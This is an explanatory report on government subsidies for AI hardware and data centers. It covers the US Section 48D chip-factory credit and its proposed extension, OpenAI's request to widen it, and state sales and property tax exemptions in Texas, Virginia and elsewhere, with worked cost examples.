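# Tax credits and subsidies for AI hardware: effects on access to compute, competition and the pace of AI progress

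## What an AI hardware subsidy is

An AI hardware subsidy is a government measure that lowers the cost of making, buying or using the machines that train and run AI models. Most of these machines are servers full of AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. People in the industry call this computing power, and often the hardware itself, "compute". Governments can pay part of the cost of a chip factory, let a firm deduct the cost of a server from its taxable income at once, waive the sales tax on the server, or buy machines themselves and share them among researchers.

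The United States, where most of the spending takes place, has no federal investment credit for buying GPUs. The Section 48D tax credit is for firms that build factories for chips or chipmaking equipment. Firms that buy the finished chips benefit mainly from the federal write-off for equipment and from state tax exemptions.

Even a small subsidy adds up because the purchases are so large. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had given investors by late October, which came to $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. These four are the leading hyperscalers, the few firms that run data centers on the largest scale. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, put their spending at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. A subsidy of one cent per dollar on the 2026 total would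 come to more than $7 billion a year, although some of the money is spent abroad and some on buildings. At Google, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure, and data centers made up the rest.

### The supply chain, and where public money enters it

Companies such as Nvidia design accelerators but usually don't own factories. A chip manufacturer, most often the Taiwanese firm TSMC, makes the chips. A server maker such as Foxconn or Dell then mounts the accelerators on boards with memory, networking and cooling. The data center owner provides the building and electricity, a cloud provider rents out the computing power, and a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses it to train and run models.

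One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centers, sells cloud services and develops models. Neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, fill one or two. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a 2026 white paper, describes a more complicated case, in which a hyperscaler doesn't own the data center but guarantees before construction that it will lease every server inside for many years.

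The United States gives its heaviest support to chip factories. The Section 48D credit now covers 35% of their qualifying spending, and the government awards a further $39 billion in incentives by competitive application, according to The Tax Adviser, an accountants' journal. The credit does not cover chip design. Leddy reported in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, wants Congress to add it. SEMI also points to rivals that support chip design, with South Korea and Taiwan offering research credits and Japan combining a 20% reduction in corporate income tax with targeted grants.

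The credit also excludes plants that assemble servers from finished chips and data centers that run those servers. The Internal Revenue Code's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit* section restricts it to facilities whose primary purpose is manufacturing semiconductors or the equipment to make them. In a letter to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked for the credit to cover AI server production and AI data centers.

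Data centers receive other forms of support. The owner of the equipment can deduct its whole cost from taxable income in the first year, which is called expensing or 100% bonus depreciation. Congress reinstated this rule in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, 2025). States and localities offer exemptions from sales and property tax. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counted 36 states with some incentive for data centers. The Senate staff paper lists two more federal tax breaks, one for investment funds that build in designated low-income areas ("Opportunity Zones") and one for real estate trusts that collect rent from data centers. Data center owners may also be able to use federal credits for clean electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* (mid-2025), but these credits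 apply to power equipment and don't lower the price of a GPU.

A model developer that rents its compute has no servers to write off, so it gains from these tax breaks only if they lead its cloud provider to charge less. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up with the benefit, which may not be the firm that claims the tax break. Direct help for these developers is mostly time on publicly funded machines.

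### What each form of support is worth

The table shows what a firm gets for the same $100 of spending. It assumes the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the 35% rate of the chip-factory credit and an illustrative sales tax of 6%.

| Form | How it works | Value on $100 of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | The firm subtracts a set share of its spending from the tax it owes | $35 |
| Deduction | The firm subtracts its spending from its taxable income | $21 |
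| Exemption | The government waives a tax otherwise due on the purchase | $6 |
| Grant | The government pays the firm cash, usually after an application | The size of the award |
| In-kind provision | The government supplies the machine or the computing time itself | No purchase to subsidize |

Governments can also lend cheaply or guarantee a private loan, which lowers the interest a borrower pays. In his letter, Lehane asked for both on behalf of American manufacturers.

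The credit and the deduction differ more than the table suggests. A tax on profit has to let firms subtract their costs, so a company that buys a $100 machine would eventually save the $21 under almost any rules. The credit is an extra saving on top of the deduction. A chip factory owner who spends $100 takes $35 off the tax bill and then deducts the remaining $65, since the law reduces the deductible amount by the credit. That deduction saves another $13.65, for a total of $48.65. A firm with only the deduction saves $21, so the credit adds $27.65.

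A tax break normally helps only a firm that owes tax. Suppose the factory owner has a $35 credit and a $10 tax bill. An ordinary credit would cancel the bill, and the owner would have to save the remaining $25 for a more profitable year. If the credit is refundable, the Treasury pays the $25 in cash. The Section 48D credit is refundable because a firm can elect to treat it as a tax payment already made and, as The Tax Adviser explains, get back whatever exceeds its liability. Expensing is not refundable, so a neocloud that is losing money has to carry its unused deductions forward, while a profitable hyperscaler can use its deductions right away.

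Expensing lets a firm take its deduction earlier, which is valuable because money in hand can earn a return. If money earns 7% a year, a dollar due in twelve months has a present value, or worth today, of about 93 cents. In a simplified schedule, a firm deducts the cost of a $100 server in five equal annual parts, starting immediately. It saves $4.20 in tax each year, or $21 in all, but the present value of those savings is only about $18.40. With expensing, the firm saves the full $21 at the start. The gain is therefore about $2.60 on $100 of spending, roughly a tenth of what the chip-factory credit adds.

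The same shift in timing appears in government revenue. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson analyzed a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would deny expensing to AI data centers without a high green-building rating. They estimated that, before counting any effect on the wider economy, the Treasury would collect $6.9 billion more in 2027 but $1.1 billion less in 2036, when firms would still be taking deductions the bill had delayed. All three work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes taxes on investment, but any model would show much the same pattern, because delaying deductions raises revenue at first and lowers it later.

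### The but-for share

Some of any subsidy goes to firms for things they would have done anyway. The but-for share is the share of subsidized investment that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose a government spends $60 million to refund 6% of the cost of $1 billion of servers. If the but-for share is 100%, each dollar of additional investment costs the public six cents. If it is 10%, only $100 million of the investment is additional, and each additional dollar costs the public 60 cents. The public cost per additional dollar is the subsidy rate divided by the but-for share.

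When a government waives a tax on servers, it loses revenue only on those that firms would have bought even with the tax. Published totals of waived tax therefore somewhat overstate the loss, especially where the exemption has increased purchases most.

Estimates of the share vary widely because nobody can observe the same firm deciding both with and without the subsidy. The Senate staff think it is very low for data centers, which in their view "do not need any special incentives in the tax code to get built". According to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026), state-level opponents similarly cite signs that much of the construction would go ahead regardless. Lautz and colleagues respond that removing expensing would discourage additional investment at the margin. Both sides could be right, since a couple of percentage points of cost may make no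 difference to most projects in the current boom but still affect the minority that are close to breaking even. The disagreement is over how large that minority is.

### A subsidy compared with what?

Calling a tax break a subsidy implies that the firm pays less than it normally would, and people disagree about what is normal. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that a generally available sales tax exemption for business inputs is not a subsidy, because it makes the tax more neutral. The Tax Foundation (2025) explains that an ideal sales tax falls only on final consumption, and that taxing business purchases as well turns part of it into a tax on investment.

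Michel's side is concerned about "tax pyramiding". A cloud provider pays $6 in sales tax on a $100 server and raises its prices to recover the money. A software company rents the server and raises its own prices. The final customer then pays sales tax on a price that already includes sales tax. Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns against tax increases, adds that if lost revenue makes the data center exemption a subsidy, every exemption for production inputs must be one too. This is a fair point about consistency, but it has less force in a state that does not tax the final digital service, because there the exemption can leave the whole chain free of sales tax.

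Critics judge exemptions against existing sales tax rules, under which a buyer owes tax on a server unless the legislature has waived it. They therefore consider the waived revenue public support. On that basis, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, counts more than $100 million a year in lost revenue in each of ten states, and more than $1 billion each in Texas and Virginia.

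In the federal debate, whether expensing (deducting the full cost of equipment immediately) is a subsidy depends on whether the tax should fall on income or consumption. Under an income tax, a firm that swaps $100 of cash for a $100 server is no poorer that day, so it should deduct the cost only as the server loses value, and an immediate deduction is a subsidy. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* implies this baseline by including bonus depreciation among the breaks to abolish. Under a consumption tax, a firm should deduct its whole investment at once because that money has not yet been consumed, and spreading the deduction over time is the distortion. Lautz and colleagues take this side.

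A small example shows how much the choice matters. A $100 server that earns $110 after one year and is then worthless returns 10% before tax.

- If the firm deducts the cost when the server wears out, it pays 21% of its $10 profit, or $2.10, and its return falls to 7.9%.
- If it deducts the cost at purchase, it saves $21 in tax and so puts in only $79 of its own. A year later it pays $23.10 on the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is exactly 10% more than $79.

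With expensing, the tax therefore takes nothing from the return on an investment that is only just worth making. The government should have collected $2.10 if the baseline is an income tax, but nothing if it is a consumption tax. Very large profits are taxed under either baseline, because the government has in effect paid for 21% of the server and takes 21% of whatever it earns. In *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax*, Michel (2026) makes a related argument against a special levy on data centers: existing taxes on profits and capital gains will already collect a share if the investments succeed.

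The neutrality argument is sound for tax breaks that any business can use, but that covers less than its supporters sometimes imply, because many data center exemptions come with conditions. The Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*, which favors the exemptions, notes that states usually require minimum levels of investment and jobs. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) points out that manufacturers get their exemptions by right, while data centers usually have to apply. The $3.3 billion in breaks that Fortune (2026) reported for a single Meta data center in Louisiana is hard to describe as general tax policy. The chip-factory credit is a subsidy on either baseline, since even a consumption tax would let the firm deduct only its $100.

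From here on, "subsidy" covers both kinds of tax break, the special favors and the ones some economists regard as ordinary good tax design, because both change what a server costs its buyer.

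## The tax credit for US chip factories and the proposal to extend it to data centers

Congress created the Section 48D credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The US share of the world's chip fabrication capacity had fallen from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Members of Congress worried about competition from China, the supply of chips for weapons and import difficulties during the pandemic. AI was not the main reason for the credit, which became law three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The credit has since become a subsidy for AI hardware because AI firms now buy so much of what the most advanced factories make.

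### Who can claim the credit, and for what

Foreign firms such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea can claim the credit for their US factories on the same terms as Intel. The law excludes any "foreign entity of concern", which mainly means companies tied to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. With some exceptions, it also excludes any firm that substantially expanded its chipmaking in one of those countries during the tax year.

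The credit covers buildings and machines that the firm has built itself or bought new. They must be integral to running a factory whose primary purpose is making chips or chipmaking equipment. Offices and other spaces unrelated to manufacturing don't count, even if they are inside the factory building.

The law calls such a site an "advanced manufacturing facility" but sets no standard for how advanced the chips must be. A plant that makes simple chips for washing machines gets the same rate as one that makes Nvidia's accelerators. The tools don't have to be made in the US either. A lithography machine from the Netherlands qualifies for the credit once a chipmaker installs it in a US factory.

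### The rate, the deadline and the payment

Whether a firm gets the credit depends on when construction begins, and the rate depends on when the equipment enters use. In 2025 Congress raised the rate from 25% to 35% for property entering use after December 31 of that year but, as Leddy notes, did not change the credit's expiry date. A $100 million machine that entered use in December 2025 therefore earned its owner a $25 million credit, while the same machine entering use a month later would have earned $35 million. The owner of a factory begun in December 2026 gets 35% on everything inside it, even if it opens in 2030, but the owner of one begun in January 2027 gets no credit.

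The higher rate also went to factories that were already partly built in 2025. Their owners had decided to build at the 25% rate, so probably little of that investment depended on the additional ten percentage points. Congress had been stricter in the 2022 CHIPS Act. For property already under construction before 2023, only costs incurred after the act became law counted toward the credit.

A chipmaker that owes little tax can take this credit as cash, but it must choose to do so on its tax return and cannot reverse that choice later. Partnerships can also take the cash. A firm that claims too much must return the excess plus 20%, unless it had reasonable cause for the mistake.

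Firms can wait more than a year for the cash. Suppose a chipmaker that owes no tax starts using a $100 million machine in January 2026. The government treats the $35 million credit as paid when the tax return is due or when the firm files it, whichever is later. For most corporations, that is April 2027 at the earliest. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the payment is worth about $32 million on the day the machine starts. Special rules shorten the delay for large projects by letting firms claim the credit on some of their spending during construction.

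### What the credit costs, and the grants beside it

The credit has no ceiling, so its cost depends on how much firms build. When Congress passed it, the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years. That estimate now looks far too low. Samsung's factories in Texas, with an estimated investment of $37 billion, alone would earn between $9 billion and $13 billion in credits if all the spending qualified. Industry groups count more than $640 billion of investment across the US chip supply chain, although their total includes design, research and materials projects that don't qualify. If half of that total qualified, the credit would cost between $80 billion and $112 billion, spread over the years in which the factories open.

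The CHIPS Act grants are better known than the tax credit but smaller. The act provided $39 billion in incentives, of which up to $6 billion could support loans and loan guarantees. The Congressional Research Service found that by January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects. TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung received about 84% of the combined total. Around 59% of the grant money was for leading-edge logic chips, the category that includes AI accelerators, and another 20% was for leading-edge memory, which accelerators also need.

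Unlike the credit, a grant requires an official to choose the recipient and negotiate terms. The department pays in installments as a company reaches agreed milestones, the last of which falls in 2033. The process has been slow. Twelve more companies had signed preliminary agreements, but as of June 2026 there was no public sign that any had received a final award.

The Trump administration has also pressed for more investment per dollar of grant. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that "4% or less" of a project's value was a more appropriate contribution. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of its planned investment. TSMC and Micron got below 4% by announcing larger investments rather than returning money, and Micron received another $275 million. The government took a 9.9% stake in Intel in return for its funding. Even for Samsung, whose grant is relatively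 large, the tax credit could be worth two to three times as much as the grant.

### Jobs and AI chips

Economists have measured the effect on jobs more carefully than the effect on chip output. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, compared counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries but no chipmaking. Assuming employment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the law added about 110 jobs per county. The economists also compared counties with fabrication plants, which stood to get most of the money, with counties that had other kinds of chip facility, and found a gain of about 180 jobs.

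Scaled up to the whole country, their estimates imply 15,000–16,000 jobs in chipmaking and, less certainly, another 15,000–30,000 in related sectors. In the affected counties, they found a clear rise in construction work but mixed evidence on total employment and output.

Hiring began to rise in mid-2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the CHIPS Act, a year before the Act became law. The economists interpret this as companies preparing for money they expected to receive. But a worldwide chip shortage that year also gave factories a reason to hire, whatever Congress did. Comparing one kind of chip county with another removes some of the shortage's effect, but probably not all of it.

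Erten and colleagues call the employment effects modest for the amount of money. Dividing the act's $52.7 billion by 30,000–45,000 jobs gives $1.2–1.8 million per job. This figure is crude because the $52.7 billion includes research funding and leaves out the tax credit, and because the job data stop at the end of 2024, when the government had only just begun to sign final awards. The economists also point out that chipmaking uses a lot of machinery and few workers, and that many supporters of the act cared more about secure supply than about jobs.

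For AI chips, most of the evidence is factory openings and schedules. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators from TSMC's factory in Phoenix, Arizona. Before a wafer becomes accelerators, another plant has to cut it into chips, test them and package them so that they can connect to other components. Unfinished chips often cross borders between these steps. Amkor, which has an award of up to $407 million, plans a packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona, but has moved the start of production from 2027 to 2028. Some AI chip production has moved to the United States, but a factory in Arizona doesn't by itself remove the dependence on Asia.

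It is also hard to tell how much of the move is due to the subsidies. TSMC brought forward its second Phoenix factory because of what an executive called "AI-related demand from our customers". Intel delayed its Ohio factory by four years despite an award of almost $7.9 billion for its projects, and said in 2025 that it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers. Both cases suggest that demand determines how fast companies build once a subsidy is in place. They don't show where TSMC would have built without the subsidies, which was the question Congress cared about most.

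### Why AI buyers wait years for the benefit

A sales tax exemption lowers the price of a server on the day of purchase. A factory credit can reach the same buyer only after a chipmaker has built the plant, installed the tools and raised output, and each of these steps can slip. The Congressional Research Service gives these dates for four of the largest projects:

| Factory | First planned start | Later plan | Reasons companies or local officials gave |
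|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Phoenix plant | 2024 | 2025 | Shortage of skilled installers |
| TSMC, second Phoenix plant | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertainty over the grant, then AI demand |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Labor and supply shortages |

Work on the site of Micron's New York project started in January 2026, and the current plan is to open about four and a half years later. At that pace, a factory begun in December 2026 to meet the deadline would open in mid-2031. The accelerators it made would be several generations newer than the ones AI companies are buying now.

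Even a finished factory may not make chips cheaper. If the credit persuades TSMC to build a plant in Arizona instead of Taiwan, it doesn't increase the number of factories in the world. And if the plant costs more to build and run in Arizona, some of the credit only covers the difference. The subsidy lowers prices for AI buyers only to the extent that it adds to the world's capacity. Buyers may still value a second source of supply in case something goes wrong in Taiwan, though that benefit won't be reflected in GPU prices.

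### Support for chip factories in other countries

Other governments subsidize chip factories in different ways. South Korea relies largely on tax credits, and in 2025 it raised its rate for large chipmakers' investments to 20%. Japan gives grants to particular projects, such as the plant TSMC completed in Kumamoto in 2024. TSMC is now building a more advanced plant beside it. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 makes it easier for member states to subsidize new kinds of chip plant under EU competition rules. Germany is contributing €5 billion, about half the cost, to a TSMC-led factory in Dresden. China invests through state funds, the latest of which began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion).

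By these standards the US credit is generous, especially because a firm can combine it with a grant, though the German example shows that a government can subsidize a single plant more heavily. When several countries bid for the same factory, part of their spending only offsets what the others spend. The bidding may still help AI companies if it leads chipmakers to build more factories in total, since most AI companies don't mind where their chips are made.

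### The fight over an extension

Congress had not extended the credit by mid-November 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, though an extension had support in both parties. In August, Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law, and Ron Wyden, its senior Democrat, promised in *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* to work for an extension. They said the credit had led to large investments across the country, including in their home states of Idaho and Oregon, and warned that ending it would make chip manufacturing in the United States more expensive.

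Several bills would also change the credit. The Building Advanced Semiconductors Investment Credit (BASIC) Act of 2025 sought a higher rate and a later deadline, but Congress has so far adopted only the higher rate. The SEMI Investment Act (H.R. 6055) would keep the credit until the end of 2031 and, according to SEMI, extend it to companies that make materials for chip factories. Its sponsors are Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, and Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, both from Pennsylvania.

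That addition has to specify which materials qualify, because a chip factory uses many ordinary chemicals. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, the bill would cover specialized materials that never end up in the chip, such as process chemicals and cleaning agents, but not generic materials used mostly for other purposes. The Treasury would publish a list every year, and companies could petition for a ruling on a product not yet on it. Another bipartisan proposal, the Semiconductor Superiority Act, would confirm that the credit is available for making chips in space.

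Chip designers also want the credit to cover them. In May 2026 a coalition of business groups asked congressional leaders to extend the credit and expand it to design and other research, arguing that the United States is one of the few major chipmaking regions without a tax incentive aimed at design. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, bases its case on cost. It cites estimates that designing a chip at 2 nanometers, the most advanced generation, costs more than $725 million, and that design costs rose 18-fold between the 65-nanometer and 5-nanometer generations. ITIF backs the STAR Act, a bill that would create a 25% credit for design.

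ITIF also expects private companies to spend $400–500 billion on chip design in the United States over ten years. If all of that qualified, a 25% credit would cost $100–125 billion. Much of the money would go to firms such as Nvidia that already lead the world and would keep designing chips without the credit. The coalition responds that rival countries are now paying for design work and that the US lead will not last by itself. That may be right, but it supports a credit on additional design spending, which would cost far less than a credit on all design spending.

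Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, takes the opposite view and calls the credit a data center subsidy that nobody is talking about. He argues that Congress could most easily stop subsidizing data centers and the AI buildout by letting the credit expire on schedule. This is consistent with his defense of sales tax exemptions, because he objects to special favors, not to tax rules open to businesses in general.

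The label is only partly right. Data centers benefit from the credit only if chipmakers pass on the saving, and chipmakers have little reason to do so while accelerators are scarce. Much of the subsidized output also goes into cars, phones and weapons. The label would fit an extension better than it fits the credit so far, since many of the advanced factories that firms would begin in 2027 or later would serve AI customers. But those customers' demand is already leading TSMC to build faster, so subsidizing the factories might change very little.

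The supporters' best reply is that even if strong demand would lead chipmakers to build factories anyway, the credit gives them a reason to choose the United States. SEMI (2026) warned in July that missing the deadline would put billions of dollars of planned investment at risk. Its members would collect the credit, so it has an interest in making this claim, but a company comparing Arizona with a subsidized site in Japan or Germany would surely consider the loss of a 35% credit.

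Even if the credit expired, payments would continue for years, because firms that begin construction in time can still claim 35% as they install equipment. Any firm planning to build in 2027 therefore has a strong incentive to start work in December 2026.

### OpenAI's request

A credit for data centers would be a much bigger change than one for materials or design. OpenAI proposed it in Lehane's letter of October 27, 2025 to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Lehane asked the administration to work with Congress on extending the credit to four groups:

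- the supply chain for chip manufacturing
- parts for the electricity grid, such as transformers and the specialized steel that goes into them
- the production of AI servers
- AI data centers

China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, a difference Lehane called the "electron gap". He wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, but argued that American industry could not supply the equipment. Orders for critical parts often took more than two years to arrive, which delayed both data centers and the grid. He said a wider tax credit would make it cheaper to raise money and reduce the risk of early investments, which would draw in private capital. He also cited an internal OpenAI analysis that projected the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure would add more than 5% to US economic growth over three years. This figure deserves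 caution because OpenAI would gain from the policy.

The argument is strongest for transformers. If a shortage of them is delaying projects, a credit that leads a company to build a transformer factory in the US would ease the shortage. Server production is a similar case. The argument is weaker for data centers, because they are the source of the demand. A credit for building them would increase demand for transformers without adding to the supply, and might raise prices.

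Extending the credit to data centers would also break with the purpose of Section 48D, which is to get chips made in the United States. Servers would count under the current definition of qualifying property, wherever their chips came from, because a data center can't operate without them. An American data center full of accelerators from Taiwan could then earn the full credit. A 35% credit on the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to Stargate, their data center program, would be $175 billion, more than four times the CHIPS Act's budget for manufacturing incentives.

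The credit is refundable, so from the start it would also help loss-making firms such as OpenAI and many neoclouds, or the partners that own their servers.

The letter also sought grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. It attracted little attention until early November, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the company's spending on data centers. Friar later said the word had made her point unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on November 6, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry.

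Altman stood by the request for a tax credit the next day. According to *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (Babu, 2025), he called it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" and argued that rebuilding American industry, from chip factories to turbines and steel, would help everyone in AI and other industries. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees with the government, but only for chip factories.

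Critics including the AI commentator Gary Marcus saw a contradiction between these denials and the letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). Altman's account of the guarantees holds up, because Lehane had requested them for expanding manufacturing, not for financing data centers. But the critics have a point about public money in general, since a 35% credit for data centers is a subsidy in the ordinary sense.

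A credit differs from a guarantee, as Altman says, and it could easily cost taxpayers more. Suppose a developer builds a $100 data center with $80 of borrowed money that the government has guaranteed. If the project fails and the site and servers sell for $30, the government loses $50. With a one-in-ten chance of failure, the expected loss is $5. The credit costs $35 whether or not the project succeeds, so the guarantee has the higher expected cost only if the chance of failure is above 70%. Guarantees are dangerous because the losses tend to come all at once, in a crash, when the government can least afford them.

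Senator Elizabeth Warren had that kind of crash in mind when she wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on November 18. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), where she is the senior Democrat, she asked whether the administration planned to support OpenAI or other AI companies with credits, guarantees or anything equivalent. She wrote that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. She suspected it of tying itself so closely to the government and the wider economy that Washington would have to rescue it. But she also wrote that the government should use tax credits and loan guarantees for critical industries and supply chains. She goes too far in describing the request for loans and guarantees as possible support for OpenAI's own data centers.

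The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), was more concerned about subsidies accumulating. Data centers in the states where OpenAI is building already receive property tax reductions, cheap land and discounted electricity, and a federal credit would add to these. Leahey would accept public support if companies disclosed these overlapping deals and gave the public enforceable benefits in return.

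Congress has not taken up the idea of a credit for data centers. Neither of the bipartisan bills that Leddy described in August 2026, the SEMI Investment Act and the Semiconductor Superiority Act, would make data centers eligible. The political mood has moved against such a credit. In the same month that Wyden called for an extension of the factory credit, his Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee proposed a new tax on data centers.

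## Tax exemptions and discounts offered to attract data centers

Many states already offer tax breaks specifically for data centers. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a National Taxpayers Union paper, Walczak (2026) counted 38 states that either exempt new data center equipment from sales tax or have no general sales tax. Only two give the exemption to every data center by right, and most of the others attach conditions.

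### How a sales tax exemption works

In Texas, a company applies to the comptroller, the state's chief tax official, before it starts buying, because earlier purchases don't qualify. Once the comptroller certifies the data center, the company gives its suppliers a registration number and they leave the 6.25% state sales tax off the bill. On a $100 million order of servers, the company saves $6.25 million on the day of purchase, whether or not it makes a profit.

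Texas exempts qualifying data centers from state sales tax on much more than chips. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers* lists servers, storage, networking equipment, software, racks, cooling systems, emergency generators and electricity. The exemption excludes equipment rented for a year or less and office supplies.

Virginia's rules are similar but set different thresholds, according to *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's audit office.

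| Exemption | Minimum investment | Minimum new jobs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, standard | $200 million over five years | 20 | 10 years, or 15 for at least $250 million |
| Texas, large projects | $500 million over five years | 40 | 20 years |
| Virginia | $150 million | 50, or 25 in distressed areas | Until 2035 |

Elsewhere the minimum investment ranges from $2 million in parts of Maryland to $450 million in Kentucky, according to Hong, so in some states small operators can't qualify. Texas also requires a single occupant that doesn't sublet, which rules out "colocation" centers, where a landlord leases space to many firms. Virginia opened its exemption to colocation tenants in 2012, and by mid-2017 they made up 135 of the 159 firms using it.

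Data centers can struggle to meet the job thresholds, even though the thresholds look low next to the investment. JLARC found that Virginia's data centers created about one job for every $6.3 million they invested. At that rate, a $150 million project would create 24 jobs, fewer than half the number the state requires.

Companies can use the Texas exemption immediately but have five years to keep their promises, so the state learns late whether they have. At a hearing in July 2026, officials said they had audited only 20 of the 138 certified data centers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that six of the 20 had broken the terms, at least four by creating too few jobs. These six must repay the waived tax. Twenty audits are too few to predict how many of the other data centers will comply.

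The largest cost to a state may come after the data center opens. Operators told JLARC that they replace or upgrade equipment every three to five years, and the exemption usually covers the replacements too. Suppose a company with a 20-year exemption fills a Texas data center with $1 billion of servers. If it replaces them every five years at the same price, it buys four sets and the state waives $250 million in sales tax. If AI chips age faster and the company replaces the servers every three years, it buys seven sets and the state waives about $438 million. The company doesn't have to create more jobs in return for the later exemptions.

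Washington State's governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year by ending the tax exemption for replacement servers, according to Robinson in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Ending the remaining exemption for new data centers would raise a little over $25 million.

Walczak would consider it normal to exempt replacement servers, since 46 states charge manufacturers no sales tax when they replace a worn-out machine. On this view, lawmakers' mistake was to present the exemption as an incentive instead of adding servers to the ordinary rules for production equipment.

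### Property tax abatements

Sales tax is due once, at purchase, but property tax is due every year on the value of land, buildings and, in many places, equipment. An abatement reduces the property tax for an agreed period. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 3% and values a company's $100 million of servers at $80 million in the first year, then $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. The company would owe $6 million over the four years, and a 75% abatement would save it $4.5 million.

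Several states offer discounts of this size. *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two tax consultants, reports that Nevada abates up to 75% for as long as 20 years, Texas abates 50% or 75%, depending on location, for ten years, and Virginia offers reductions of up to 80%. They add that companies and governments don't usually publish the deals they negotiate.

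Property tax is the main public return from a data center, so a county that grants a large abatement gives up much of what it stands to gain. Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the world's largest data center market, collected more than $154 million in property tax on computer equipment in fiscal 2018. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) found that in the five localities with mature markets that it examined, data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue.

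The split between state and local taxes also helps explain the politics, because a data center can be very good for a county's finances but not for the state's. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) estimated that data centers' activity in fiscal 2024 and 2025 would bring localities $3.6 billion over five years and the state $1.7 billion. The exemption waived $3.2 billion in those two years, most of it state revenue.

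### What the exemptions were expected to cost

When Texas created its data center tax exemption in 2013, lawmakers expected the state to lose at most $14 million over the next two-year budget (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*). The exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026 (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*).

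The comptroller's office now projects that Texas's data center tax breaks will cost $3.3 billion in the 2028–29 budget, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*. That is more than 230 times the first forecast, and it is probably too low, since the state's chief revenue estimator told senators that the next projection would be "significantly higher". Ten facilities had qualified by the end of fiscal 2020, but the state certified 59 in fiscal 2026 and expects to add about ten a month.

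The first forecast was roughly right for data centers at the time. But Texas had not capped the exemption, so when companies began spending billions of dollars on AI servers, its cost rose with their spending without legislators having to approve the increase.

The cost of Virginia's exemption also rose, from about $3 million in fiscal 2010 to $93 million in 2015 and $928 million in 2023. The exemption made up 53% of the state's spending on economic incentives over the decade to fiscal 2024, according to JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*. In fiscal 2025, data centers bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and reported 1,610 new jobs. They saved $1.9 billion in state and local tax that year, about 50% more than a year earlier.

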